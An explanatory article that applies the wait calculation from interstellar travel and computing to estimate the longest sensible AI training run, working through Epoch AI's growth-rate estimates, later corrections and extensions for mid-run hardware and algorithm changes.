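# How long should an AI training run last when hardware and algorithms keep improving?

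## The wait calculation: when starting later means finishing sooner

A wait calculation finds the best time to start a long task when the means of doing it keep improving. The usual example is a starship crew that sets out on a voyage of several centuries to a nearby star. Engineers keep building faster ships, and a second crew leaves a hundred years later and arrives before the first. The first crew would have arrived sooner if it had waited for the faster ship. But waiting also takes time, and a crew that always waits for the next ship never leaves, so there should be a best departure date between leaving immediately and waiting forever.

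AI developers face the same kind of choice. In a training run, a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers (its parameters) by passing large amounts of data through it on many chips at once, which takes weeks or months for the largest models. A developer who starts today uses today's chips and methods, while a competitor who starts half a year later can use faster chips and better methods, and may have the stronger model by the same date. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, applies the wait calculation to this decision. Earlier authors worked out the calculation for spaceflight and scientific computing, where the reasoning is easier to see.

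### Units and growth rates

Developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is one arithmetic operation on a chip, such as multiplying two numbers. The total for a run, its training compute, depends on how fast the chips work and for how long. The speed a developer can afford depends on price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys, which Sevilla and colleagues express in FLOP per second per dollar.

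Researchers also keep finding training methods that reach the same model performance with fewer operations. Algorithmic progress is the factor by which the compute needed for a given performance falls each year. If that factor is three, a model that took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP last year takes 10²⁴ FLOP this year. Effective compute accounts for both hardware and methods by multiplying the FLOP used in training by the efficiency of the algorithms. The two runs in the example have the same effective compute.

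Improvements like these compound, so it helps to describe them by a continuous growth rate, g, the natural logarithm of the yearly factor. A factor of 3 a year gives g = ln 3 = 1.10. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by g, here 0.693 / 1.10 = 0.63 years, or 7.6 months. This example is realistic. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, cites three estimates for large language models, at which the compute needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months. Growth rates are also convenient because they add when two improvements multiply each other, as faster chips and better algorithms do.

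Most of what follows uses the e-folding time, 1/g, which is the time something growing at rate g takes to multiply by e, or about 2.72. It equals about 1.44 doubling times. For something that triples every year, it is 10.9 months.

### The overtaken starship

Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, describes an "incentive trap". As long as would-be voyagers expect technology to keep improving, they expect a later ship to overtake them and settle the destination first, so a whole civilisation may put off leaving. Kennedy argues that the trap has an end, because at a given rate of growth one departure date minimises the total of waiting and travel time. A crew that leaves then arrives before any crew that leaves earlier or later.

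Kennedy's example is a trip to Barnard's Star, about six light years away. Centauri Dreams, a website on interstellar flight, starts with a ship that travels at 150 kilometres per second and would take 12,000 years to get there. It then quotes Kennedy's first estimate that, if the achievable speed doubles every 100 years, a voyager can wait 690 years, make the journey in 100, and arrive 790 years from now. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes the optimum from the same paper, a departure in about 635 years and a voyage of 145 years, with growth of about 1.4% a year. That crew arrives after 780 years, ten years before the faster ship that leaves 55 years later.

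*Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (Heller, 2017) gives the general formula. Suppose a trip would take τ₀ years at today's best speed, and that speed grows by a fraction r each year. A ship that leaves after t years needs τ₀ / (1 + r)ᵗ years for the trip, so the crew arrives t + τ₀ / (1 + r)ᵗ years from now. For a long trip, this sum falls at first, because each year of waiting shortens the voyage by more than a year, and later it rises. If speed grows at 4.72% a year and the trip would take 100 years today, the crew arrives soonest by waiting 33.1 years before leaving. They arrive 54.8 years from now, after 21.7 years in flight.

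Heller then finds that waiting stops being worthwhile when the trip would take less than 1 / ln(1 + r) years at today's speed. Since ln(1 + r) is the growth rate g, this threshold is 1/g. At 4.72% a year it is 21.7 years, the same as the flight time in the example. The distance and the ship's speed matter only through the travel time. At this growth rate, a crew should wait until it can reach its target in under about 22 years, and then go.

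Kennedy's figures also fit the formula. If speed doubles every 100 years, its e-folding time is 144 years, and for a trip that would take 12,000 years today the formula gives a wait of 638 years, within a few years of the published optimum. The 1.4% growth rate fits too if it refers to the energy available for propulsion, because speed rises only with the square root of energy. Heller applies the rate to speed itself, which would make the best voyage last about 72 years instead of 145.

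The 4.72% growth rate deserves less trust than the formula. Heller calculates it from two vehicles, a steam locomotive of 1804 that moved at about one metre per second and the Voyager 1 probe, which was leaving the solar system at 17 kilometres per second in 2015. Speed therefore doubled about 14 times in 211 years, or once every 15 years. Heller does not claim that the trend will continue, and he accepts the resulting numbers only "with reservation". A reader commenting on Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017) went further, objecting that Voyager 1 left Earth in the 1970s and so nothing had supported the trend for forty years. This seems a fair criticism of the 21.7 years but not of the formula, which gives a different threshold for a different growth rate.

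Ship speed also has a ceiling, the speed of light. Heller accounted for this by redoing the calculation with growing energy in place of growing speed, for a trip to Alpha Centauri that would take 100 years today. The best wait shrank from 33.1 years to 32.8. The change is small because the best launch speed, 19.6% of the speed of light, is still well below the limit. In general, a ceiling on improvement makes the best departure earlier because there is less to gain by waiting.

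### A large job on a computer

Seven years before Kennedy, astronomers at the University of Arizona studied the same problem for computing in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999). A researcher with a fixed budget and a large calculation to run can buy a computer now and start, or wait and buy a faster one for the same money. The paper is partly a joke, but the algebra is sound. It uses a version of Moore's law in which the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months.

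Let N be the number of months that the job would take on a computer bought today. After a wait of s months, the same money buys a computer 2^(s/18) times as fast, and the job takes N × 2^(−s/18) months. The time from today to the finished result is therefore

T(s) = s + N × 2^(−s/18).

The first term grows by one month for every month of waiting. The second term shrinks, and it shrinks more slowly as the wait gets longer. T is at its lowest where the two changes cancel, which is where the derivative of T with respect to s equals zero:

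1 − N × (ln 2 / 18) × 2^(−s/18) = 0,

or, after rearranging,

N × 2^(−s/18) = 18 / ln 2 ≈ 26.0 months.

The left-hand side of the last line is the job's running time on the new computer, and the right-hand side does not depend on N. So for any job too large to start today, the right time to start is when the computers on sale could finish it in 26 months. Solving for the wait gives s = 26.0 × ln(N / 26.0).

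Gottbrath and colleagues give the example of a job that would take 41.2 months on a computer bought today. By their formula, the researcher should wait 12 months and then run the job for 26 months on a new computer. It finishes after about 38 months, 3.25 months sooner than if it had started at once. The gain grows quickly with the length of the job. For a job that would take 100 months today, the researcher should wait 35 months and run it for 26, which finishes it after 61 months, more than three years sooner. For any job under 26 months, the formula gives a negative wait, which means the best starting date has already passed and the researcher should begin immediately.

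The threshold can be explained without calculus. When computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows by just under 4% a month, so waiting one month to start takes just under 4% off the running time. For a 26-month job, that saves about one month, so the job finishes at about the same time either way. For a 41-month job, the same wait saves more than a month and a half, so the job finishes sooner. For a 13-month job, it saves only two weeks, so the job finishes about two weeks later. In general, a short wait reduces the running time by a fraction equal to the growth rate g times the wait, so the gain and the loss balance when the running time is 1/g.

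| What improves | Doubling time | Growth rate g, per year | Threshold, 1/g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starship speed in Kennedy | 100 years | 0.0069 | 144 years |
| Vehicle speed in Heller | 15 years | 0.046 | 21.7 years |
| Computing power at a given price in Gottbrath and colleagues | 18 months | 0.46 | 26 months |

### A fixed job or a fixed date

The starship crew and the astronomer both have a fixed job and want to finish it as soon as possible. An AI developer may instead want the best model that a run can produce by some date, such as a planned release, with no set amount of training to complete. Sevilla and colleagues set up the problem this way.

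Call the date D and the start of the run S. The run lasts D − S, and if its speed is fixed at the start and grows at rate g with the starting date, the work done by the deadline is proportional to

e^(gS) × (D − S).

A later start raises the first factor and lowers the second. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives g × (D − S) − 1 = 0, so the best run length is D − S = 1/g, the same as in the fixed-job problem.

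The two answers agree because the start that finishes a given job earliest also gets the most work done by that finishing date. If another start could do more work by then, it would have finished the job sooner. The astronomers' example illustrates this with a deadline of month 38, where one unit of work is what today's computer does in a month. Starting today gives 38 units. Starting after 24 months gives a computer two and a half times as fast but only 14 months to use it, for about 35 units. Starting after 12 months gives 41.2 units, which is the size of the job the researcher was trying to finish.

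In both versions, a run should last no longer than 1/g, whatever the size of the job or the date of the deadline, provided that later starts bring the expected improvement. If the job is small or the deadline is near, the run should start immediately and last less than 1/g.

A run slightly longer or shorter than the best length does nearly as much work. By the deadline formula, a run 25% longer than the best length does 97% of the greatest possible work. Larger errors lose more, with a run half the best length doing 82% and a run twice the best length doing 74%. For a job of fixed size, the finish date similarly changes little with the length of the wait. By the formula of Gottbrath and colleagues, a researcher with a 40-month job who waits about two years before buying a computer finishes at roughly the same time as one who starts at once. Waiting the ideal 11 months would let the researcher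 finish less than three months sooner.

This also holds when growth is not steady. The gain from a short extra wait depends on how fast things are improving at that moment, so the g in 1/g is the growth rate at the start of the run. Kennedy, answering readers at Centauri Dreams, said his method also covers accelerating growth. If growth is about to speed up sharply, however, there may be a second, better starting date further ahead, which a comparison of this month with next month will miss. Kennedy thinks a leap large enough to justify such a wait is unlikely in space travel, arguing that individual discoveries are already part of the overall growth rate. Applying that judgement to other fields would require evidence.

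Two assumptions remain. The first is that whoever starts gets no benefit from later progress. The astronomer keeps the same computer, and the voyagers' "technological level will remain static" once they leave, in the words of Kennedy (2013). The second is that progress continues whether or not anyone starts. A reader at Centauri Dreams challenged this, pointing out that if everyone waited, the sales that pay for better computers would collapse. The reader's example was a computation that ran for a year in 1982 on a $100,000 machine and that a $400 home computer could later repeat in under two hours, which made it somewhat tempting to conclude that waiting would have been wiser. (In fact, if computer speed doubles every 18 months, a one-year job finishes soonest if it starts at once, however fast computers later become.) The objection has little force for a single astronomer, whose purchase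 makes no difference to the chip industry, but more for a large AI developer, whose orders help pay for the next generation of chips and whose own runs are one source of better methods.

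## The basic model of the longest sensible training run

Sevilla and colleagues consider a developer who has a fixed sum to spend on chips and wants to train a model by a deadline T (the date D of the previous section). The developer chooses a day S on which to buy the chips and start the run. The run then lasts until the deadline, and the developer cannot exchange the chips for better ones.

### Hardware alone

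Let H(t) be price-performance at time t. Sevilla and colleagues assume that it grows smoothly at the rate g_H:

H(t) = H₀ × e^(g_H × t).

A developer who buys chips at time S gets H(S) FLOP per second for each dollar and uses them for a time T − S. The training compute per dollar by the deadline is therefore

F(S) = H(S) × (T − S).

Since the budget is fixed, the start that gives the most compute per dollar also gives the most compute in total. F has the same form as the deadline problem in the previous section, with g_H as the growth rate. Its derivative is

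dF/dS = H(S) × [g_H × (T − S) − 1],

which is zero when exactly 1/g_H remains before the deadline. The best run length is therefore

L = 1/g_H.

The budget does not appear in this formula, so a developer with $1 billion should train for as long as one with $10 million, but use a hundred times as much hardware.

The value of g_H comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, which covers 470 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips developers use to train most large models) released between 2006 and 2021. The price-performance of these GPUs doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72 years). This gives g_H = ln 2 / 2.46 = 0.281 and a best run length of about 3.6 years. This is longer than the astronomers' 26 months because Gottbrath and colleagues assumed a faster doubling, every 18 months.

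The answer depends somewhat on which chips one counts. The GPUs commonly used in machine learning research doubled in price-performance every 2.07 years, which would make the best run 3.0 years long. For the GPUs with the best price-performance in each month, the doubling time was 2.95 years and the best run would last 4.3 years. Epoch AI preferred the figure for the whole sample, partly because it suspected that machine learning laboratories had moved to better GPUs over time, which would make the chips themselves seem to improve faster than they did.

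Sevilla and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a budget of $1 billion, a deadline of 2030 and a price-performance of 6.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar in 2022. The table gives the totals for several starting dates, assuming that the chips always run at their full rated speed. Real runs are slower, but a constant loss of speed lowers every total by the same fraction, so it doesn't change the best starting date.

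| Start of the run | Run length | Price-performance, 2022 = 1 | Training compute by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8 years | 1.0 | 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 2024 | 6 years | 1.8 | 2.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Mid-2026 | 3.6 years | 3.5 | 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 2028 | 2 years | 5.4 | 2.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 2029 | 1 year | 7.2 | 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

The developer who buys right away trains for eight years but ends up with about 65% of the compute of the developer who waits until mid-2026.

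### Adding algorithms and budgets

A developer who waits to start a training run can use better chips and better algorithms, and developers usually choose the algorithm before a run begins. A locked-in improvement is one that a run can use only if it was available at the start. In the basic model, improvements to both chips and algorithms are locked in.

Let A(t) be the efficiency of the best algorithms at time t, growing at rate g_S. The developer now wants the most effective compute by the deadline, which is

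E(S) = A(S) × H(S) × (T − S).

The product A(S) × H(S) grows at the rate g_H + g_S. Replacing g_H with this sum in the earlier derivation gives L = 1/(g_H + g_S).

Sevilla and colleagues took g_S from a 2020 measurement by Hernandez and Brown, who found that algorithmic efficiency in computer vision had improved 44-fold in seven years. This is a growth rate of ln 44 / 7 = 0.541, or a factor of about 1.7 a year. Adding it to the hardware rate gives 0.822 and a best run length of 1.2 years. The article's headline claim that large training runs are likely to last less than 14 to 15 months comes from this result. Sevilla and colleagues called the algorithmic rate the biggest uncertainty in their model and suspected that some algorithms had improved faster than the computer vision rate, which would make the best run shorter.

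If a developer's training budget also grows every year, a later start means more money as well as better chips. Sevilla and colleagues estimated budget growth indirectly, from the growth of training compute. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) had found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months once deep learning took over in the early 2010s. The model uses a doubling time of 6.3 months, which the article converts to a growth rate of 1.31. Subtracting 0.281 for better chips leaves g_I = 1.03 for budgets, so spending multiplies by about 2.8 each year.

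The subtraction attributes to spending all growth in training compute that hardware does not explain. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge in a note that some of this growth came from longer runs, which makes 1.03 slightly too high, but they judged the effect small.

| What improves while the developer waits | Sum of growth rates, per year | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.281 | 3.6 years |
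| Hardware and algorithms | 0.281 + 0.541 = 0.822 | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budgets | 0.281 + 1.03 = 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budgets | 0.281 + 0.541 + 1.03 = 1.85 | 6.5 months |

Budgets have the largest effect in this table, but a larger budget only pays for a bigger run, whereas better chips and algorithms let the developer do more with each dollar. The two results that include budgets therefore apply to a developer that wants to train the largest possible model by the deadline, whatever it costs. They also assume that the developer cannot use later funding to add chips to a run that has already started. If it can, it has much less reason to wait for a larger budget.

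### Corrections to the 2022 figures

Epoch AI has revised the article three times, so readers may come across figures it has since withdrawn. In September 2022 it corrected the result for hardware and budgets. The result for all three growth rates stayed wrong until June 2023, when Nick Gabrieli noticed the mistake. The calculation had used 3.84 for g_I, although the article itself gave 1.03, and so produced a best run length of 2.5 months instead of 6.5. A growth rate of 3.84 would mean that training budgets multiply by more than 40 every year. In May 2026 Epoch AI added a case in which the developer keeps adding chips during the run but cannot change the algorithms, for which the best length is 10.2 months.

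The 2.5-month figure still appears in the results table of the copy of Sevilla and colleagues' article on the website GreaterWrong. On the forum LessWrong, a reader asked why g_I had two values, and another commenter pointed out that Epoch AI had corrected its own site but not the forum's copy. Even on Epoch AI's site, the conclusion still gives the best length as between 2.5 months and 3.6 years, and the introduction still gives it as under three months for developers who cannot upgrade their hardware. A remark that budgets have grown about ten times as fast as price-performance also looks left over from the uncorrected version, because 1.03 is less than four times 0.281.

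### Why the result is an upper limit

The formula gives the best length for a developer who cares only about effective compute at the deadline, but Sevilla and colleagues present that length as the longest that makes sense. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, a post by a participant in a 2023 research mentorship programme with Epoch AI, gives one reason, which is that developers also want to release models early. A developer who gives any weight to speed will choose a shorter run, so the formula's answer is an upper limit.

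Many developers have no fixed deadline and could continue a run for as long as the model keeps improving. Sevilla and colleagues argue that competition has much the same effect as a deadline. Many laboratories start runs at different times, and in any quarter the most compute-intensive release will come from the laboratory whose run was closest to the best length. If a laboratory trains for much longer than that, a rival that started later will have a stronger model on the same day. This argument works if the laboratories have similar budgets, because a rich laboratory can choose a poor run length and still release the largest model.

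Uncertainty about future progress may also shorten runs. Sevilla and colleagues did not model this effect, but they borrowed the idea from portfolio theory that an investor who is unsure of the future should avoid tying up capital for long. A developer who has not yet started can respond to an unexpectedly good chip or method, whereas one who is halfway through a long run has already spent the money. Technical failures are another reason to keep runs short. The article cites the logbook of Meta's language model OPT, which engineers could train on 128 machines for no more than a day or two at a time before a failure needed manual repair.

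The model also counts the full purchase price of the chips against a single run, as if they were worthless afterwards, but the developer can use them for its next AI model or rent them out. *Empirical Evidence* treats this as one of the two most serious problems with the model, because it makes buying chips shortly before a deadline look much more wasteful than it is.

The result depends heavily on this assumption, and it changes if the developer rents chips. A developer who rents pays for chip-hours, and a thousand chips for a hundred hours cost the same as a hundred thousand chips for one hour, so the length of the run no longer affects how much compute the money buys. Rental prices fall over time, so the cheapest plan is to wait until just before the deadline and rent an enormous number of chips for a very short run. In practice, this plan fails because a developer can divide training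 among only so many chips before extra ones stop helping, and no cloud company has unlimited chips to rent. Sevilla and colleagues accept that their model does not apply to a developer who rents a small fraction of the available capacity. They were mainly interested in the largest runs, and some of the labs doing them, such as Google and Meta, owned their hardware.

A reader of the GreaterWrong copy added that the model ignores electricity. The developer pays for a chip once but for power throughout the run, so including the power bill would shorten the best run. The reader thought the headline lengths would change little if the energy efficiency of chips improves about as fast as their price-performance. That seems right where electricity is a small part of the total cost.

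These considerations all point towards shorter runs, so it is reasonable to treat 1/g as a ceiling, but it is a poor guide to how long a typical run should last. A ceiling can still be useful to people outside the laboratories. When a reader asked why Epoch AI had published advice that might help developers, one of the authors answered that the result makes it unlikely that someone will surprise the world with a highly capable model trained in secret for years. He also expected that developers had already optimised the length of their large runs.

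### The 2025 estimate

The algorithmic rate in the 2022 article most needed replacing because it described computer vision, not language models. *Empirical Evidence* replaced it with a newer estimate from Epoch AI and kept the other growth rates. The best run length fell from 14.6 to 10 months with hardware and algorithmic progress included, and from 6.5 to 5.4 months with all three growth rates included.

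In July 2025 Epoch AI published its own update, *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027*, by Luke Emberson and Yafah Edelman. They counted hardware and algorithms only. Their median estimates were a factor of 3 a year for algorithmic progress and 1.35 a year for price-performance. The arithmetic is short:

- g_S = ln 3 = 1.099
- g_H = ln 1.35 = 0.300
- g_S + g_H = 1.399
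- L = 1 / 1.399 = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

Algorithmic progress accounts for nearly four fifths of the combined rate. By the same formula, the longest sensible run would be 3.3 years if only hardware improved and 10.9 months if only algorithms improved.

Emberson and Edelman carried the uncertainty in each trend through the formula and obtained a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months around the estimate of 8.6. Most of that width comes from algorithms, for which their central estimate is a factor of 3 a year and their range is 2 to 6. With hardware held at 1.35, a factor of 2 gives a best length of 12.1 months and a factor of 6 gives 5.7 months. Varying hardware from 1.25 to 1.47, with algorithms held at 3, only shortens the best length from 9.1 to 8.1 months. (Combining the slow ends of both ranges gives 13.1 months, a little less than the published 14.2, perhaps because Epoch AI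 rounded the slow end for algorithms up to 2.)

One anecdote is a rough check on the combined rate. In Filan's interview *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, Sevilla mentioned that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had trained an equivalent of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, for about $700. Karpathy guessed that the original had cost about $100,000. A 143-fold fall in cost over five years corresponds to a growth rate of 0.99 a year for hardware and algorithms together, which gives a best run length of 12 months. This is a single small model and the original cost is a guess, but the result lies within Epoch AI's interval.

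Leaving out budgets makes a large difference. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. Emberson and Edelman attribute a factor of about 1.4 a year to longer runs, which leaves about 3.6 for more and better chips. Combining this with a factor of 3 a year for algorithms would shorten the best run to about 5 months. They left budgets out because they believe developers can add newly bought chips to a run in progress with some engineering effort. They think hardware progress still matters because a developer that buys a chip now gives up the chance to buy a better one later.

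The rate of hardware improvement has probably risen since the 2022 study. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Replacing the earlier annual growth factor of 1.35 with 1.49 shortens the best run from 8.6 months to 8.0. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the newer one weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it and adjusts for the precision of the arithmetic.

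Price-performance improves less smoothly than the model assumes. In the same data, it rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's new generation of chips. In the last quarter of 2024, a dollar spent on the Blackwell-generation GB200 bought 1.9 times the performance of a dollar spent on the older H100 and H200.

When hardware improves in generations, only algorithms improve between chip releases, and at a factor of 3 a year the best run is 10.9 months long. If a new generation is due before the deadline, the developer should compare a full-length run on the old chips with a shorter run on the new ones. If the new chips double price-performance, the shorter run is better as long as it can last at least 2.5 months. The best length may therefore be well above or below 8.6 months, depending on when the next chip arrives. Sevilla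 and colleagues expected that hardware jumps would sometimes shift the best length by a few months, and Emberson and Edelman did not expect them to change the conclusions substantially. This seems right for the ceiling on run lengths, but a particular developer should pay more attention to Nvidia's release dates than to the average growth rate.

### The cost of missing the best length

Epoch AI's estimates do not include the cost of choosing a different length. The previous section gave a few values for it, and the general formula follows from the same model. With the deadline fixed, a run of length L starts at T − L, when the combined quality of chips and algorithms is lower than at the deadline by a factor of e^(−gL). Effective compute is therefore proportional to

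L × e^(−gL),

where g is the sum of the growth rates. At the best length, L = 1/g, this equals 1/(g × e). For a run x times as long as the best, L = x/g. Dividing the two gives the share of the greatest possible effective compute that the run achieves:

x × e^(1−x).

The table applies this to a best length of 8.6 months. Its percentages are calculations from the model and not measurements of real runs.

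| Run length | Multiple of the best length, x | Share of the best effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.12 | 28% |
| 3 months | 0.35 | 67% |
| 4.3 months | 0.5 | 82% |
| 6 months | 0.70 | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 1 | 100% |
| 12 months | 1.40 | 94% |
| 17.2 months | 2 | 74% |
| 25.8 months | 3 | 41% |

Any run between about 5 and 13 months achieves at least 90% of the maximum. A developer who trains for a year instead of 8.6 months, for example, loses only 6%. Being wrong about the growth rates also makes little difference. If a developer plans for 8.6 months and the best length turns out to be 14.2 months, the top of Epoch AI's interval, the run still achieves 90% of what was possible. If the best length is 6.1 months, the bottom of the interval, the run achieves 94%.

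Much longer runs fall behind shorter ones that start later. Sevilla told Filan that a developer who planned a ten-year run would be "completely outclassed" by others who started in its final year. At 2025 growth rates, a one-year run ending on the same day would have about 29,000 times the effective compute for the same money. Filan compared this to an interest rate in reverse, since a dollar is more useful later than now.

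A three-month run reaches two thirds of the best effective compute. The developer could make up the difference by spending 1.5 times as much on chips or by moving the deadline back about three and a half months. If the chips have no other use, the extra spending is a loss. But the three-month run also frees the chips more than five months earlier than the run that reaches the best effective compute. Even with the larger purchase, it uses only about half as much chip time, weighting each chip by its price. A developer with other work for the chips may well find the shorter run cheaper.

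The flatness of the curve also weakens the argument that competition pushes laboratories towards the best run length. A laboratory that trains for half that length can match a perfectly timed rival by buying 21% more hardware, and laboratories' training budgets differ by much more than that. Competition should eliminate runs of several years, but it gives developers little reason to choose nine months over five.

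## What can still be changed after a run has started

The basic model assumes that a developer trains to the end with the chips, money and algorithms of the first day. In practice, developers can adopt some improvements during a run. Suppose a better training method appears in March. If a developer can add it to a run that started in January, that run uses the method from March onwards and has two more months of training than a run started in March. If not, a developer who starts in March has the better method for the whole run and may end up with the stronger model. An improvement is therefore a reason to wait only to the extent that it can't be added later. Chips, money and algorithms differ in how far a developer can change them during a run, and the best run length depends heavily on which of them can still be changed.

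### Money that arrives during the run

Hardware swapping means adding or replacing chips during a run. It is possible because developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters and the state of the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters). Sevilla and colleagues point out that a developer could stop a run, save this state and resume on different hardware.

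Being able to swap chips during a run matters to a developer who keeps receiving money, but not to one with a fixed budget. Every dollar of a fixed budget yields the most compute by the deadline if it is spent at the same moment, so the developer should spend the whole budget then.

Let I(t) be the total money available by time t, growing at the rate g_I. The developer spends I(S) on chips at the start and spends new money on chips as soon as it arrives. At a later time u, money arrives at the rate g_I × I(u) and buys chips with the price-performance H(u), which then work for the remaining time T − u. The compute by the deadline is

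F(S) = H(S) × I(S) × (T − S) + ∫ H(u) × g_I × I(u) × (T − u) du,

where the integral runs from S to T. The first term is the work of the starting chips, and the second is the work of the chips added later. With L written for T − S, the derivative with respect to S is

H(S) × I(S) × [(g_H + g_I) × L − 1 − g_I × L].

The two terms with g_I inside the expression cancel, which leaves

H(S) × I(S) × (g_H × L − 1).

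The best run length is then L = 1/g_H, the same as when only hardware improves. With the 2022 figures, it rises from 9.1 months to 3.6 years.

The cancellation occurs because waiting a month doesn't improve what that month's new money can buy. A developer who waits has the extra money when the run starts, but one who has already started spends the same amount on the same chips that month. Waiting does help with the money already in hand, because it will buy better chips next month. Hardware progress therefore stays in the formula even though the run keeps receiving new chips.

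### New chips with fixed algorithms

The case that Epoch AI added in May 2026, which Sebastian DeLorenzo developed, combines hardware swapping with algorithms that stay fixed from the first day. Effective compute is then A(S) × F(S), with F(S) as above. Setting its derivative to zero gives

(1 + g_S / (g_I + g_H)) × g_H × L + [g_S × g_I / (g_I + g_H)²] × (e^((g_I + g_H) × L) − 1) = 1.

No algebraic formula gives L, but the published answer of 10.2 months (0.85 years) is easy to check. The 2022 rates are g_H = 0.281, g_S = 0.541 and g_I = 1.03, so g_I + g_H = 1.311.

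- The first term is (1 + 0.413) × 0.281 × 0.85 = 0.337.
- The second term is 0.324 × (e^1.114 − 1) = 0.324 × 2.048 = 0.664.
- The sum is 1.001, which equals 1 within rounding.

Budget growth did not affect the best run length when only hardware improved, but here it makes the best run shorter than the 14.6 months for hardware and algorithms alone. A developer who starts a month later loses only a month of work from the starting chips, because the later chips arrive on the same dates either way. In return, the developer gets better algorithms, which raise the value of all the compute in the run, including compute from chips not yet bought. In a run of 10.2 months at these rates, chips added after the start do about 40% of the work. The faster the budget grows, the more a developer gains by waiting for better algorithms.

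This affects the 2025 estimate of 8.6 months. Emberson and Edelman left budgets out of Epoch AI's calculation because developers can add chips in mid-run, but by DeLorenzo's equation, omitting budgets is exact only if algorithms are not locked in. Their rates for hardware and algorithms, together with budgets that grow by a factor of about 2.7 a year (the 3.6-fold yearly growth in chips divided by 1.35 for better price-performance), give a best length of 6.7 months. This figure is a calculation from the model, not a published estimate. The simplification makes little difference, since an 8.6-month run would still achieve about 97% of the effective compute of a 6.7-month run.

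### Better algorithms in mid-run

Sevilla and colleagues do not work out the opposite case, in which the starting chips are locked in and the developer adopts every better algorithm as it appears. The derivation below extends their model to cover it. With a fixed budget, the run works at a constant speed, and each moment's work counts at the efficiency of the algorithms available at that moment:

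E(S) = H(S) × ∫ A(u) du = H(S) × [A(T) − A(S)] / g_S,

where the integral again runs from S to T. Setting the derivative to zero gives

g_H × [A(T) − A(S)] = g_S × A(S).

Since A(T) / A(S) = e^(g_S × L), dividing both sides by A(S) and rearranging gives

L = ln(1 + g_S / g_H) / g_S.

With the 2025 rates, this is ln(1 + 1.099 / 0.300) / 1.099 = 1.40 years, or 16.8 months. That is almost twice the 8.6 months for locked-in algorithms. With the 2022 rates, it is 23.8 months instead of 14.6. Growing budgets don't change the result if the developer spends new money on chips as it arrives.

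The 16.8 months is still much less than the 3.3 years for hardware alone. When algorithms improve during the run, its first months contribute much less than its last ones, so the developer gives up less by waiting for better chips. Better algorithms that can be added during the run are not a reason to wait by themselves. If chips stopped improving, this developer should start at once, however fast algorithms improved.

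A run can probably adopt some algorithmic improvements after it starts, but not others. Let a be the growth rate from improvements it can adopt and b the rate from those it can't, so that a + b = g_S. The same derivation gives L = ln(1 + a / (g_H + b)) / a. The table shows the result for the 2025 rates.

| Share of algorithmic progress that a run can adopt | Best run length |
|---|---|
| None | 8.6 months |
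| A quarter | 9.6 months |
| Half | 10.9 months |
| Three quarters | 13.0 months |
| All | 16.8 months |

The best length rises slowly at first as the share of algorithmic progress that a run can adopt increases. If a run can adopt half of all algorithmic progress, the best length is only about two months longer than in the basic model. A run of well over a year makes sense only if it can adopt nearly all algorithmic progress.

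The formula also assumes that training done with an older algorithm keeps its value after the algorithm changes, which may not be true. OpenAI kept changing the architecture and settings of OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2, during training. It then trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch with the final design, and reported that Rerun won 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five after 20% as much training. Part of that reduction came from lessons that OpenAI could only have learned during the first run, so the comparison overstates how much efficiency is lost by changing a system mid-run. Still, it suggests that a model that has been changed many times can be much less efficient to train than a new one.

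### Planned changes during pretraining

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, by far the largest stage for most models, the model learns to predict text, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, reason and use tools. The wait calculation mainly concerns pretraining, during which developers routinely change several things.

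*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes many changes made during training. For the smaller model, Flash, the developers raised the batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment of its parameters) to 75.5 million tokens. They lengthened the training passages in steps from 4,000 tokens to a million, and near the end they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, to a tenth of its earlier value. After the first trillion tokens, they also switched the model from dense attention, which compares every token with every earlier one, to sparse attention, which compares each token with only a selection.

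DeepSeek also changed its methods when training became unstable. Both models contain many specialised sub-networks, and a routing network sends each token to a few of them. Sudden jumps in the error sometimes disrupted training, and returning to an earlier checkpoint did not stop them from recurring. The developers therefore built a system that detects a jump, rewinds the run a short way and uses slightly older parameters to choose the sub-networks before returning to normal training. This adds about 20% to training time while it is active.

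*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the electronics company Xiaomi, describes another change made partway through a run. Xiaomi trained the language part on text alone, then attached separately trained image and audio components and continued training everything together. The smaller model processed 26 trillion tokens in the first stage and 22 trillion in the second, while the larger model processed 27 trillion and then 3 trillion. A developer who follows this plan can keep improving the image and audio components until the second stage begins.

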